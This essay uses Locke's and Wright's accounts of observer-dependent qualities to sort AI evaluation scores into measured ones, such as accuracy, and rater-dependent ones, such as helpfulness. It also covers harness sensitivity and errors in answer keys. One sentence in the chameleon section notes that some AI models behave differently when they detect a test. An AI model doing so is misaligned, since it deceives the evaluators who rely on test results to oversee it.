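# Measured and rater-dependent properties of AI models: which evaluation results depend on the observer

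## Locke's distinction and two ways of scoring an AI model

An evaluation of an AI model gives the model a set of inputs under stated conditions and turns its outputs into a score. Companies quote these scores in their marketing, app developers use them to choose a model, and they play a part in compliance with laws such as the EU's AI Act. Some scores come from an instrument, a program that compares each answer with a stored correct answer and counts the matches. Others come from people or other AI models that read the output and judge how good it is.

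Suppose a language model answers 400 of 500 fixed questions correctly, or 80%. A panel of people also rates the helpfulness of its replies to everyday requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and the mean rating is 4.2. The developer would probably print both numbers under the model's name in one table. Many readers would suspect, though, that the 4.2 describes the model and the panel together, whereas the 80% describes only the model.

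In 1689 the English philosopher John Locke distinguished primary qualities from secondary ones. He held that primary qualities, such as shape, belong to a thing whether or not anyone perceives it, while secondary qualities, such as colour and felt warmth, are powers to produce sensations in a perceiver. If accuracy is like shape and helpfulness is like colour, evaluators can compare accuracy scores across laboratories freely, but can compare helpfulness scores only if they know who did the rating. The parallel may be wrong or only partly right, and experiments can settle some of that question.

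### Where a rater can enter

The National University of Singapore's page *Current LLM evaluations do not sufficiently measure all we need* splits an evaluation into two parts, a set of tests with metrics and a summary of the results. Splitting it further makes it easier to see which steps depend on someone's judgement.

| Part | The 80% result | The 4.2 result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the trained language model | the same model |
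| Items | 500 questions | everyday requests |
| Conditions | the harness: software that prompts the model, gives it tools and extracts its answer | a harness, plus whatever the panel sees and the instructions it gets |
| Scorer | an answer key and a program that checks for matches | the panel |
| Average | share of questions answered correctly | mean of all the ratings |

A rater is a person or an AI model whose judgement supplies the score. In the helpfulness result, the raters are listed in the scorer's row. In the fixed test, they may have made their judgements earlier, when somebody wrote the answer key. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes how researchers often treat expert annotators' labels as "ground truth", and how annotation teams often use agreement between annotators as a stand-in for truth because it is easy to calculate even when nobody knows the true answer. If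 three experts agreed on the 500 answers, the program only applies judgements they made before anyone ran the model.

That doesn't necessarily make the key arbitrary. A label can be clearly wrong even when the right one is unknown. In the same paper's example, labeling a photo of a tree "strawberry" is a mistake whether or not anybody knows the species. But listing a program as the scorer does not show that the evaluation is free of raters.

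Averaging also involves choices, because somebody has to pick the panel and decide how to combine its ratings. A mean of 4.2 can come from a panel where four-fifths of the ratings are 4 and the rest are 5, so everyone is fairly content, or from one where four-fifths are 5 and the rest are 1, the lowest rating on the scale.

People who run evaluations already use a version of this distinction. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) is a guide to checking automated tools that search the records of AI systems for particular features. For an objective feature, such as whether a call to a tool succeeded, it recommends measuring directly or using one careful grader, with extra graders only to catch lapses of attention. For harmfulness, quality or tone, it recommends several raters because they will often disagree. If two people count the messages in a conversation and get different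 totals, at least one has made a mistake, but they may disagree about its tone without either being mistaken.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which language researchers record how they ran an evaluation with human judges, makes a similar distinction. An assessment is objective if repeating it on the same output always gives the same score, and subjective if it consists of ratings, opinions or preferences. The form treats this as a feature of the scoring method, separate from the quality being assessed. Its example is friendliness, which researchers usually ask people to rate but could also score by counting certain words. The count would be the same whoever did it, but it is less clear that it would still measure friendliness. A repeatable method therefore does not by itself make an observer-dependent quality observer-independent.

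Lists of what evaluations measure often mix measured properties with rater-dependent ones. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting evaluations, places accuracy under "model properties" along with interpretability, which it explains as the understandability of the model's decisions. Understandability depends on an observer. The word "performance" does little to separate the two kinds of property. The glossary of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines it as the observed value of a metric, so both 80% and 4.2 count as performance.

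### Locke's three sorts of quality

Locke's discussion fills about ten pages of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, in book II, chapter 8. He was influenced by the chemist Robert Boyle, who thought matter consists of tiny particles whose size, shape and motion explain everything else bodies do.

Locke first distinguishes ideas from qualities, which ordinary speech mixes up. An idea is what the mind perceives in itself, and a quality is a power in a body to produce an idea. For example, a snowball's qualities include its powers to produce the ideas of white, cold and round in an observer.

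The primary qualities are solidity, extension, figure (shape), motion or rest, and number. No body can be without them. If you keep dividing a grain of wheat until the pieces are too small to see, each piece still has some solidity, size and shape.

Locke writes that secondary qualities, such as colours, sounds, tastes and smells, are "nothing in the Objects themselves, but Powers to produce various Sensations in us". The particles of a violet act on the eye and nose, and the observer sees blue and smells a sweet scent. The power depends on the primary qualities of the particles, but the sensation of blue resembles nothing in them. Locke thinks ideas of shape do resemble the shapes that cause them.

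Wilson (2016) argues in *Primary and Secondary Qualities* that for Locke a brown table really is brown, and that its brownness is a power it has because of its primary qualities. He rejects the tempting reading that colours, for Locke, exist only in the mind. Wilson's best evidence is the third sort of quality on Locke's list, the power of one body to change another, as when the sun whitens and melts wax or fire makes lead fluid. Nobody thinks that the softness of melted wax is a quality in the sun, but people do think of the sun's warmth that way. Locke replies that the powers to warm a hand and to melt wax are in the sun in the same way, and that both depend on the primary qualities of its particles.

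Most of Locke's examples point out an inconsistency in what people believe. A fire that feels warm at one distance causes pain closer up. Everyone agrees that the pain is not in the fire, so Locke asks why they think the warmth is, when the same fire produced both in the same way. Porphyry, a red and white stone, loses its colours in the dark, though the darkness changes nothing in the stone. Pounding an almond changes its colour and taste, though a pestle can only rearrange its parts.

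Locke's best-known example is a bowl of water that feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. The same water cannot be both hot and cold, so the heat and cold we feel cannot be in the water as we feel them. Locke explains this by supposing that warmth in a hand is a motion of tiny particles in the nerves. If the water's particles move faster than those in one hand and slower than those in the other, the water will speed up the particles in the first hand and slow down those in the second, so it will feel warm to the first and cold to the second. He adds that shape never varies this way, since no object feels square to one hand and like a globe to the other.

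Edwin Curley argued in 1972 that Locke did not mean to show that hands are unreliable judges of temperature, as readers might naturally conclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities in Early Modern Philosophy* (2022) calls his argument decisive, but notes that scholars still disagree about what the examples are for. The Locke scholar Ayers points to the mechanism, in which felt heat and cold correspond to an increase or decrease of motion in the hand, not to the absolute speed of the water's particles. On that account, neither hand is wrong, since the water does warm one and cool the other.

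A long, patient explanation from an AI model may help a beginner but waste an expert's time. If the beginner rates it 5 and the expert rates it 2, both may have correctly judged what the reply did for them. If so, an evaluator who treats the gap as error will discard accurate information about the model.

In Locke's terms, neither of the imaginary model's scores measures a primary quality. The closest things it has to primary qualities are the numbers set by training, which exist whether or not anyone runs the model and which explain how it behaves. The 4.2 measures a power to produce a certain judgement in readers, so it belongs with colour and warmth. The 80% also measures a power, that of producing text that matches a key when a harness runs the model. This looks like the sun's effect on wax, since the thing affected is not a mind.

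The Oxford Handbook chapter *Primary and secondary qualities* describes how the meaning of "primary" has shifted. For Locke and his contemporaries, primary qualities were the basic ones that explained all the others. Philosophers today mostly mean qualities that do not depend on a perceiver, whether or not they are basic. Someone who identifies a surface's colour with its disposition to reflect light now counts as holding a primary-quality view of colour, even though physicists explain that disposition by something more basic. An accuracy score of 80% could be primary in this weaker sense even if it is not basic. This is the sense that matters for evaluators, who want to know whether a result would have been different with other observers.

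### Four claims in one analogy

Nobody appears to have applied Locke's distinction to evaluation scores in print. The nearest precedent concerns machine intelligence as a whole. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, so one person may find a machine intelligent where another does not. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, takes him to mean that intelligence is response-dependent. A response-dependent property is one a thing has because suitable observers respond to it in a certain way under suitable conditions. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, accepts that general reading but disputes the details, and uses the colour red to introduce the idea. Both philosophers discuss the observer's side of Locke's contrast, but neither treats a test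 score as the counterpart of shape.

Philosophers have borrowed secondary qualities before, as a model for moral qualities, and the Oxford Handbook chapter calls the loan risky because the distinction is itself in dispute. The same caution applies here. It would be a mistake to argue that helpfulness must depend on raters because colour depends on perceivers. What the analogy can do is supply claims that evaluators can check without first settling what colour is:

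- Measured scores do not depend on raters.
- Measured scores carry over from one setting to another.
- Rated scores depend on the observer.
- Evaluators should design and report the two kinds of evaluation differently.

A score can be independent of raters without carrying over to other conditions. A program may check every answer, so that no rater affects the result, and the score may still drop when a different harness prompts the model. Locke's grain of wheat gives less support to carrying over than it seems to, because every fragment has some shape but not the shape of the whole grain. Similarly, a model will have some accuracy on any test with an answer key, but 80% on one test does not imply 80% on the next. The answer key is also the obvious place to check for dependence on raters. George Berkeley objected to Locke that shape varies with the perceiver just as warmth does, and a similar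 objection applies to answer keys.

Rated scores can depend on the observer even when raters agree. Nearly everyone sees snow as white, but on Locke's account its whiteness is still a power to produce a sensation. Evidence that ratings vary between raters therefore does not show what kind of property the ratings describe. Wilson notes an odd consequence of treating qualities as powers over minds: a thing could lose such a power through a change in the minds alone. For example, if a developer left a language model unchanged for a year while its users got used to something better, its rating could fall from 4.2 to 3.6. Its score on the 500 questions would still be 80%, because the model, the questions and the answer key would be the same.

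The claim about design is a recommendation, so it needs its own argument. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026), a study of people working with AI systems, provides part of one. In its two datasets, participants' ratings tended to rise and fall together. In the larger comparison, with 191 cases, opinions of the outcome and of the AI agent had a rank correlation of 0.60 (1 would mean that both put the cases in the same order). In the second dataset, with 42 cases, ratings of usefulness and speed correlated at 0.67, but speed and confidence correlated at only 0.26, which could be chance. The researchers therefore scored the quality of the work separately, against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and kept the participants' ratings for comparison.

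The correlations alone don't show that one general impression influenced all the answers, since an agent that produces good work may also deserve a good opinion. The better reason to score quality separately from users' ratings is to avoid circularity. If those ratings define quality, a researcher who studies how quality relates to users' experience is partly comparing the ratings with themselves. A separate rubric score avoids this, although someone still has to apply the rubric.

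## How to tell whether a property depends on its observers

The philosopher Crispin Wright devised a test for observer-dependence that works even when all observers agree. The test is whether people's careful judgements determine which things have a property or only track which things already have it.

The question goes back to Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but they disagree about why. Socrates thinks the gods love an act because it is pious, which treats piety like shape. Euthyphro thinks an act is pious because the gods love it, which treats piety like colour. Comparing examples would not settle the disagreement, because both men would sort every act the same way.

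Suppose a panel gives high ratings to all the helpful replies and to no others. The raters may be good at spotting helpfulness, or a reply may count as helpful because raters like these approve of it. The scores would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether helpfulness depends on the raters.

### The equation and the chameleon

Wright takes the point on which Socrates and Euthyphro agree and writes it as a general equation, in which x is any thing, F is a property and S is a person judging:

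x is F ↔ S judges that x is F, under certain conditions

The double arrow means "if and only if". Wright adds the conditions because he does not think that whatever seems red to someone is red. According to Hossein Khani in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the surface must be in full view, fairly close, nearly still, and lit as it would be outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must have normal eyesight, pay attention, know what the colour word means, and have no doubt that all these conditions hold. Wright wants conditions that are statistically normal for looking at colours, not ideal ones.

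The philosopher Mark Johnston pointed out that creating these conditions can change the thing being judged. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer has to turn on the light to judge its colour properly, but the chameleon then turns green to match the carpet. The observer would therefore judge it green under good conditions, so the equation wrongly implies that it was not red in the dark.

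Wright's solution is to put the conditions first:

If the conditions hold, then (x is F ↔ S judges that x is F)

He calls this a provisional equation. It compares the animal's colour with the observer's judgement only while the light is on, when the chameleon is green and the observer judges it green. It therefore implies nothing about the chameleon's colour in the dark. Evaluators face the same limitation with AI models that behave differently when they detect a test, because ratings from the test then apply only to behaviour during the test.

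### Four requirements

Provisional equations can be true of shapes as well as colours, so we cannot tell which side explains the other just because an equation is true. Wright checks the equation against four requirements to find out.

The equation must be knowable a priori, which means that anyone who understands the word can work out just by thinking that the equation is true. For example, you don't need an experiment to learn that red things look red to normal people in good light, although you do have to look at a tomato to learn that it is red.

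The viewing conditions must be substantial, meaning more than "whatever it takes to get the right answer". Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, gives an example of an equation that fails this requirement: a thing is square if and only if it looks square, in conditions suitable for judging shape by sight, to people who can identify shapes accurately by sight. This is obviously true, but only because the conditions already guarantee a correct answer. You could write an equally true and uninformative equation for any visible property.

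The conditions must also be independent of the facts in question. If they required the object's colour to stay the same while S looked at it, they would presuppose that the object had a colour before S judged it, so S's judgement could hardly be what gave the object its colour.

Finally, there must be no better explanation of why the equation meets the other three requirements than that people's judgements determine the property. Wright's example of a property that fails this requirement is pain. Anyone who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if they judge that they are, and this equation meets the other three requirements. But the obvious explanation is that people are directly aware of their own pain, not that their judgement creates it.

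### Why red passes and square fails

Wright thinks red meets all four requirements. People who understand the word know that red things look red in normal conditions, and he can describe those conditions without mentioning the colour of anything or defining them as whatever makes people judge correctly. He sees no better explanation for the match between people's judgements and what is red than that the judgements determine what counts as red.

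A square table top looks like a rhombus or a trapezium from most positions, so an observer has to view it from several to judge whether it is square. Its shape must not change while she walks round it, but requiring this assumes that it already has a shape. To avoid this problem, Wright suggests that several observers could look from different positions at the same moment and pool their verdicts.

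Wright finds no answer to the other difficulty, which is that people can measure whether something is square. A square has four equal sides and four right angles, so a table top that measures 100 centimetres by 104 is not square, however many people think it is. In his words, "operational criteria dominate the visual". Careful looking usually agrees with careful measuring, at least roughly, but people know this from experience and could not work it out from the meaning of "square". The equation for square is therefore not a priori, and judgements by eye track shape but do not determine it.

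Instruments can measure colour too, but manufacturers set them up to agree with how things look to people. If a new colour meter classed ripe tomatoes as green while everyone with normal eyesight still saw them as red in daylight, we would conclude that the meter was wrong. Similarly, a laboratory might build a program to predict how warm users will find a reply. The program might be quick and perfectly repeatable, but users' impressions could still show that it was wrong.

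One dispute about the test concerns intention. People usually know what they intend unless they are deceiving themselves, but requiring that they not be self-deceived comes close to requiring "whatever it takes" to be right. Wright therefore drops this requirement and presumes that people are not deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are. Miller (2008), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, objects that the same defence would make shape depend on judgement too, which would defeat the purpose of the test. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by listing conditions that somebody can check, instead of presuming that raters are suitable unless there is evidence that they are not.

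### Accuracy, warmth and helpfulness

Wright did not write about AI models, and neither do the philosophers cited here who discuss his test. The verdicts below come from applying the test to a new subject, so they rest only on the arguments given for them.

The easiest case is "scored 80% on test T". Suppose a careful reader goes through all 500 answers and has the impression that 80% are correct. If a count then finds 390 correct answers, the score is 78% and the reader was wrong. Understanding what "scored 80%" means isn't enough to know that a reader's impression would match the count. If she counts as she reads, her judgement is based on the count. So the property fails the test for observer-dependence, for the same reason as square. This leaves open who decided what the answer key should contain, but once there is a key, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

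Suppose a model is warm if its replies give most users an impression of warmth, which is roughly how some AI researchers define it. The definition might require that the users are fluent in the language, read the whole conversation and do not know which company made the model. The equation between being warm and seeming warm to these users is then a priori, because it follows from the definition. None of the conditions mentions warmth, and an evaluator can check each one without asking whether anybody's verdict was right. There is also no better explanation of why the users' impressions match the model's warmth, since the definition leaves nothing else for those impressions to track.

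Judging how warm a model is takes many conversations, and the model must not change during them. A similar requirement caused trouble for shape, but it need not cause trouble here, because an evaluator can require that the trained model and its harness stay the same without assuming anything about how warm the model is.

Warmth therefore passes the test, but mostly because the definition covers only perceived warmth. People who call a friend warm usually mean that the friend cares about them, and a confidence trickster can seem warm without caring at all.

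The wording of questions to users also matters. Yates distinguishes equations that mention a response such as approval from those that repeat the original word, as in "x is good if and only if people judge that x is good". He doubts that anyone could know the second kind a priori, because the word being explained appears in the explanation. Wright accepts the repetition because he is not trying to define one concept in terms of others. An evaluator who is defining a score has less reason to accept it. Readers of the results learn more from answers to "Did you feel that the writer wished you well?" than from answers to "How warm was this?"

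According to *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995), an account of an observer-dependent property has to specify the response, the beings who have it, and the conditions under which they have it. A table that lists only "warmth: 4.2" omits all three.

### What "warm" would name

Even if a model's warmth depends on users' responses, it isn't obvious what "warmth" refers to. Johnston, who introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989, explored the view that such a property is a disposition to produce certain responses. Redness would be the power to look red to normal people in normal conditions, and a model's warmth would be its power to seem warm.

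Philip Pettit prefers a different view, developed partly with Frank Jackson. In *Response-Dependence Theories*, Pettit (2005) argues that "red" may refer to an ordinary physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light, and that people's responses explain why the word refers to that property and not another. Speakers learn "red" from how things look. When they disagree, they discount some appearances, such as those in bad light, until they are all talking about the same thing.

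Pettit's view makes better sense of some everyday explanations. We want to say that a tomato looks red because it is red. If being red is just the power to look red, this sounds as empty as saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. The same goes for saying that users find a model warm because it is warm.

The difference affects whether an evaluator can measure warmth with a program. On Pettit's view, warmth might be some pattern in the text, such as acknowledging the feelings a user has described, and a program could then detect it. On Johnston's view, a program that detected the pattern would be measuring only a cause of warmth. Pettit's view also requires users to converge once they have discounted misleading impressions. Hossein Khani reports that Jackson and Pettit accept that observers may not converge on any such property. If one group of users finds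 jokes warm and another finds them cold, and nobody was tired or careless, there may be no single pattern that "warm" refers to.

### Why helpfulness is mixed

Suppose someone asks a model why their printer won't print, and the model replies with a list of steps. A rater reads the reply and gives it 5 out of 5. The user follows the steps exactly, but the printer still doesn't work. Most people would then say that the reply had seemed helpful but wasn't. The result of trying the steps overrides the rating, much as a ruler measurement overrides an estimate by eye, so helpfulness fails Wright's test for requests like this one.

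Other requests have no equivalent of the printer. If someone asks for comfort after a death, or for ten possible names for a boat, it is hard to think of a result that would show the reply was unhelpful if the person still found it helpful after thinking about it. Helpfulness in these cases is much more like warmth. Many requests are somewhere in between. For example, a correct explanation of a tax rule can still confuse the reader, who is the authority on whether she is confused but not on the tax rule.

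In another argument with the same result, Wright (1995) proposes in *Truth in Ethics* that if our beliefs represent independent facts, those facts should explain other things besides the beliefs. The ice on a frozen pond, for example, explains not only why people believe the pond is frozen but also why the goldfish gather near the bottom, why someone slips, and why a Celsius thermometer on the surface reads zero. Wright doubts that moral facts explain anything besides our moral beliefs.

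Correct advice about a printer can fix the printer even if the owner follows it while thinking it is useless. A warm reply, in the sense defined above, may keep somebody chatting for another hour, but only because of the impression it made.

"Helpful" therefore covers at least two properties. One is perceived helpfulness, the degree to which raters judge an output helpful, which depends on the raters just as perceived warmth does. The other is success at the user's task, which does not depend on them. A panel's rating of 4.2 measures perceived helpfulness, and it is evidence of task success only if raters can tell from reading a reply whether it will work.

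### Choosing suitable raters

An obvious way to improve a helpfulness panel is to recruit good judges of helpfulness. Wright considered a similar idea in ethics, using the example of judging that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. A good judge would look into Jones's motives and the consequences he could have foreseen, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and give the matter full attention. But a callous person could do all this and still get it wrong, so Wright adds that the judge must be "a morally-suitable subject", with the right principles or feelings.

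The equation no longer works with this addition, because deciding which principles are right is itself a moral question. The conditions now assume the kind of facts that the judgement was supposed to determine. They also nearly guarantee a correct verdict, since it is unclear how a judge with all the right principles and no errors could go wrong. Wright concludes that moral qualities are not like colours, but he does not think they are like shapes either, because they lack the variety of effects that shapes have.

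If an AI laboratory asks 200 applicants to rate 20 trial replies and hires the 50 whose ratings are closest to those of its own staff, the staff have already decided which replies are helpful. The panel can at most apply their standard to new cases. The laboratory may want this, but it cannot then claim that the panel's approval makes a reply helpful.

For requests like the printer one, selecting raters for accuracy makes sense. A laboratory can check whether raters predict which replies will get printers working, just as a surveyor can check an assistant's estimates of length against a tape measure. The standard is then whether the printer works, and the raters are an easier substitute for testing replies on printers. But a laboratory can't consistently pick raters because they are right about helpfulness and also treat their verdicts as what makes a reply helpful.

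Wright can avoid the same problem for colour, even though testing people for colour blindness involves showing them coloured things. If normal eyesight is simply the kind most people have, the test needs no prior knowledge of which things are really red. A laboratory could likewise avoid circularity by dropping raters who often disagree with the majority, but it might lose experts along with careless raters. An expert may often disagree because she correctly finds that long introductory explanations are no use to her.

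It is safer to choose raters by facts that an evaluator can state without using the word "helpful", such as the raters' languages and occupations, whether they have tried the task and whether they read the whole reply.

### Error, disagreement and arbitrariness

Observers can be wrong about a property even if it depends on them. In his 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, Wright notes that even judgements about what is funny can be insincere, idiosyncratic or "just plain wrong", and adds that nothing about the Chernobyl disaster was funny. Similarly, warmth depends on impressions, but a rater who mixes up the ends of a five-point scale and gives a friendly reply a 1 for warmth has made a mistake.

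A property can also look different to different observers without depending on them. The Oxford Handbook chapter on primary and secondary qualities points out that a shape looks different from different positions, while the shape itself seems to exist whatever the viewer's position. Similarly, if one rater sees the first half of a conversation and another sees the second half, they may disagree because they saw different text, not because of the kind of property they are rating.

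Disagreement about a property can indicate that it depends on its observers if nobody is at fault. Wright compares believing that our judgements represent independent facts to trusting a camera. If two photographs of the same scene are incompatible, one of the cameras was faulty or somebody misused it. Anyone who thinks that judgements of a property work this way has to hold that every real disagreement about it involves a fault in someone's information or reasoning. This seems untrue of jokes, because two people can know all the same facts and still disagree because they have different senses of humour.

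Wright allows two exceptions: faultless disagreement can also arise because a word is vague, or because one person wants stronger evidence than another before accepting a claim. Disagreement due to vagueness is common in ratings. If one rater gives a reply 4 and another gives it 5, they may have the same opinion of it and differ only about where "good" ends and "very good" begins. Such a gap is not evidence that the property depends on its observers.

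Wright then considers properties that consist in how most people respond under usual conditions. He finds that faultless disagreement about such a property is impossible, apart from those two exceptions. You and I may have different senses of humour, but if we disagree about whether most people would laugh at a joke, at least one of us is wrong. In the same way, two raters can differ about whether a reply is warm without either being mistaken, but if two evaluators disagree about whether most adult users in Canada would find it warm, at least one of them is wrong.

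In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle distinguishes two senses of "subjective". A claim is subjective in the first sense if its truth depends on the attitudes of the person judging, as with the claim that Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens. A thing is subjective in the second sense if its existence depends on minds. Claims about such a thing can still be true or false whatever the attitudes of the person judging. For example, an object is a screwdriver only because people make it, use it or regard it as one, so Searle calls this feature observer-relative, but somebody who takes the screwdriver for a chisel is still wrong.

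A panel's mean rating is a fact of this kind. If 100 raters gave scores that add up to 420, the mean is 4.2, and anyone who reports 4.5 has made an error. "Received a mean rating of 4.2 from this panel" fails Wright's test just as "scored 80% on test T" does, since both are matters of arithmetic. A claim about how helpful the model is, based on the 4.2, does depend on observers, because it is about how people respond and the panel is only some of those people.

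Judgments about an observer-dependent property can also be right or wrong. Wright denies that "whatever we say about colour goes", since objects have real colours and some observers are in no position to see them. Yates similarly says that a thing's disposition to cause responses in people is not obviously less real than the disposition of like charges to repel each other.

### Who is normal for a chatbot?

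*Red, Bitter, Good* (Railton, 1998) offers a definition on which colour depends on how people respond but would not change if their responses did. A thing is red if it would look red to normal humans as they actually are, in the circumstances that are actually normal. The word "actually" fixes the reference to people with present-day eyesight. Suppose surgeons altered everyone's vision overnight, so that grass looked red and post boxes looked green. Many philosophers find it absurd to say that grass would then be red. On this definition it would still be green, because it would still look green to people with eyes like ours.

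Fixing the observers in this way would help evaluators interpret cases like the unchanged model whose rating fell from 4.2 to 3.6 as its users' expectations rose. If helpfulness were defined by how the first year's users respond, the model would be exactly as helpful as before, and the 3.6 would measure how a different set of observers responds. A laboratory comparing models over several years would need a fixed reference like this, although it could not restore last year's users' earlier expectations to have them rate new models.

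Not everyone thinks the observers should be fixed. Yates does not share the intuition about colours, and Railton argues against fixing the observers for value, using a story that Yates retells. In a future where people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship, Ed shares a taxi with Ethan, the man he was cloned from, and a stranger called Bill. Neither Ed nor Ethan knows they are related, and Ed would get more out of talking to Bill. If our present feelings about kinship determined what is good, it would be better for Ed to talk to Ethan. Railton thinks this is the wrong result because it is Ed's life.

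Helpfulness seems closer to Ed's case than to grass. A reply is meant to help the person who receives it, and the preferences of last year's users matter little to her. So a developer deciding what to release should probably use current users as the reference, while a researcher measuring change over time should keep the reference fixed. They may publish different numbers for the same model, and both numbers may be correct.

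For colour, it hardly matters which "normal" people Wright consults, because most humans have similar colour vision. Chatbot users differ much more in what they need, so it matters more which of them count as normal. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this as a recurring problem for theories that define a value by our responses, because we may not all respond in the same way.

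Suppose a model has 60 users who are beginners and rate its long explanations 5, and 40 who are experts and rate them 2. The mean is 3.8, a score nobody gave. If the normal user is the most common kind of user, the normal rating is 5. But if each beginner has one conversation and each expert has three, experts account for 120 of the 180 conversations. The mean per conversation is then 3.0, and the rating in a typical conversation is 2. The model is the same in every calculation, so the result depends on whether the evaluator counts users or conversations. For many purposes, the evaluator should instead report "5 for beginners and 2 for experts".

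The definition has to specify the circumstances of judgement as carefully as the people who judge. Wright could specify daylight for judging colours because people so often look at things in it. People usually read a chatbot's reply when they have asked the question themselves and want the answer. A paid rater who reads forty strangers' conversations in an afternoon is in a different position, like someone judging colours under a street lamp. Even if she judges well, her verdicts are not the ones the definition refers to.

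## What an accuracy score fixes and what it leaves to convention

Once an answer key exists, nobody's opinion of a model can change how many of its answers match the key. But the same model can get different scores on the same questions, depending on how people choose to ask them and mark the replies.

Accuracy is the mean of a set of marks. Let xᵢ be 1 if the model's answer to item i matches the key, and 0 if it doesn't. Over n items:

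accuracy = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

A model that gets 320 of 400 items right has an accuracy of 0.80, or 80%. Evaluators usually treat the 400 items as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, since a different 400 would have given a slightly different result. The standard error estimates how large such differences tend to be:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

For a score of 80% on 400 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 76% to 84%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many items.

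The formula is right only if the items are independent. Suppose the 400 questions come in groups of five, each group about one passage, and the model always gets all five right or all five wrong. The test then has only 80 independent items. The standard error is about 4.5 points, and the interval runs from 71% to 89%.

When two models take the same test, comparing their separate intervals can make a difference look less certain than it is. Suppose a second model gets 332 items right, or 83%. The two intervals overlap a lot, but if the models' marks differ on only 20 items, with the second model right on 16 and the first on 4, the standard error of the 3-point gap is about 1.1 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Readers can't calculate that standard error from the two percentages alone, so it helps if evaluators publish the marks for each item.

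The standard error covers only chance variation in which items were drawn. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that larger tests and tighter intervals only improve the estimate of how a model would do on more questions of the same kind. A new prompt can therefore move a score well outside its 95% interval even when the statistics are correct.

### The conditions behind the number

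For the test item "How many days are there between 3 March and 1 April?", the answer key gives 29. Someone who counts only the days strictly between the two dates gets 28, so whoever wrote the key had to choose a reading.

The evaluator then has to choose a prompt, which may ask for only a number or ask the model to reason first. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and the sampling settings control how much, so the same model may answer 29 on one run and 28 on the next. The harness may give the model a calendar tool or cut it off after 200 words. Finally, a program has to find the answer in the reply, and a simple program may miss an answer spelled out as "twenty-nine". The model has no definite score on the item until someone has settled all of this.

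Researchers have changed these conditions one at a time to see how much each matters. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) report the most extreme result for prompts. They changed only formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and the marks between parts of the prompt, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points for Llama 2 13B, a small, old model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried twelve prompt templates on newer models and concluded that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring programs, which marked correct answers wrong when the wording was unexpected.

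The marking program alone can change a model's score considerably. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public leaderboard that included hard mathematics questions. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when the company replaced the program that extracted and compared answers, 3,751 models gained an average of 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points, although they were no better at mathematics than before.

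In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of sampling by changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. On small tests from mathematics competitions, scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Some of these tests have only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. Evaluators can reduce this error by averaging many runs.

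The harness affects scores most when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. *Why benchmarking is hard* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Computing resources also affect scores. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic varied only these resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and found a 6-point gap between the most and least generous settings.

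These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show which condition matters most in general and shouldn't be added together. But each is larger than the 2-point standard error in the example above. A table that prints "80% ± 2" may therefore give the sampling error accurately but omit the larger uncertainty from the test conditions.

### Mistakes in the key

Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, gives ImageNet as a classic example of a benchmark, a standard test that many laboratories use. It has thousands of images with "ground-truth" labels describing what each shows, and a program compares the model's labels with these. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, and at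 least 3.3% on average across ten well-known datasets. They used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and then paid people to check the items.

Tests for language models also contain errors. For years, developers quoted scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, as a measure of general knowledge. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had people recheck thousands of its questions. They estimated that 6.49% contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key, two correct options or an unclear question. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they analysed.

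Errors in the answer key lower the scores of good models most. If 24 of 400 keyed answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 94%, and a model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. A weak model with 200 wrong answers loses little by comparison, because it would have got many of those 24 questions wrong anyway.

Faults in a test can hide a large difference between models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 405B each made 45 errors. *GSM8K-Platinum* (Vendrow et al., 2025) revised the test by correcting wrong answers in the answer key and removing ambiguous questions. On the revised version, Llama made 17 errors and Claude made 2, so most of the errors originally counted against the models were faults in the test.

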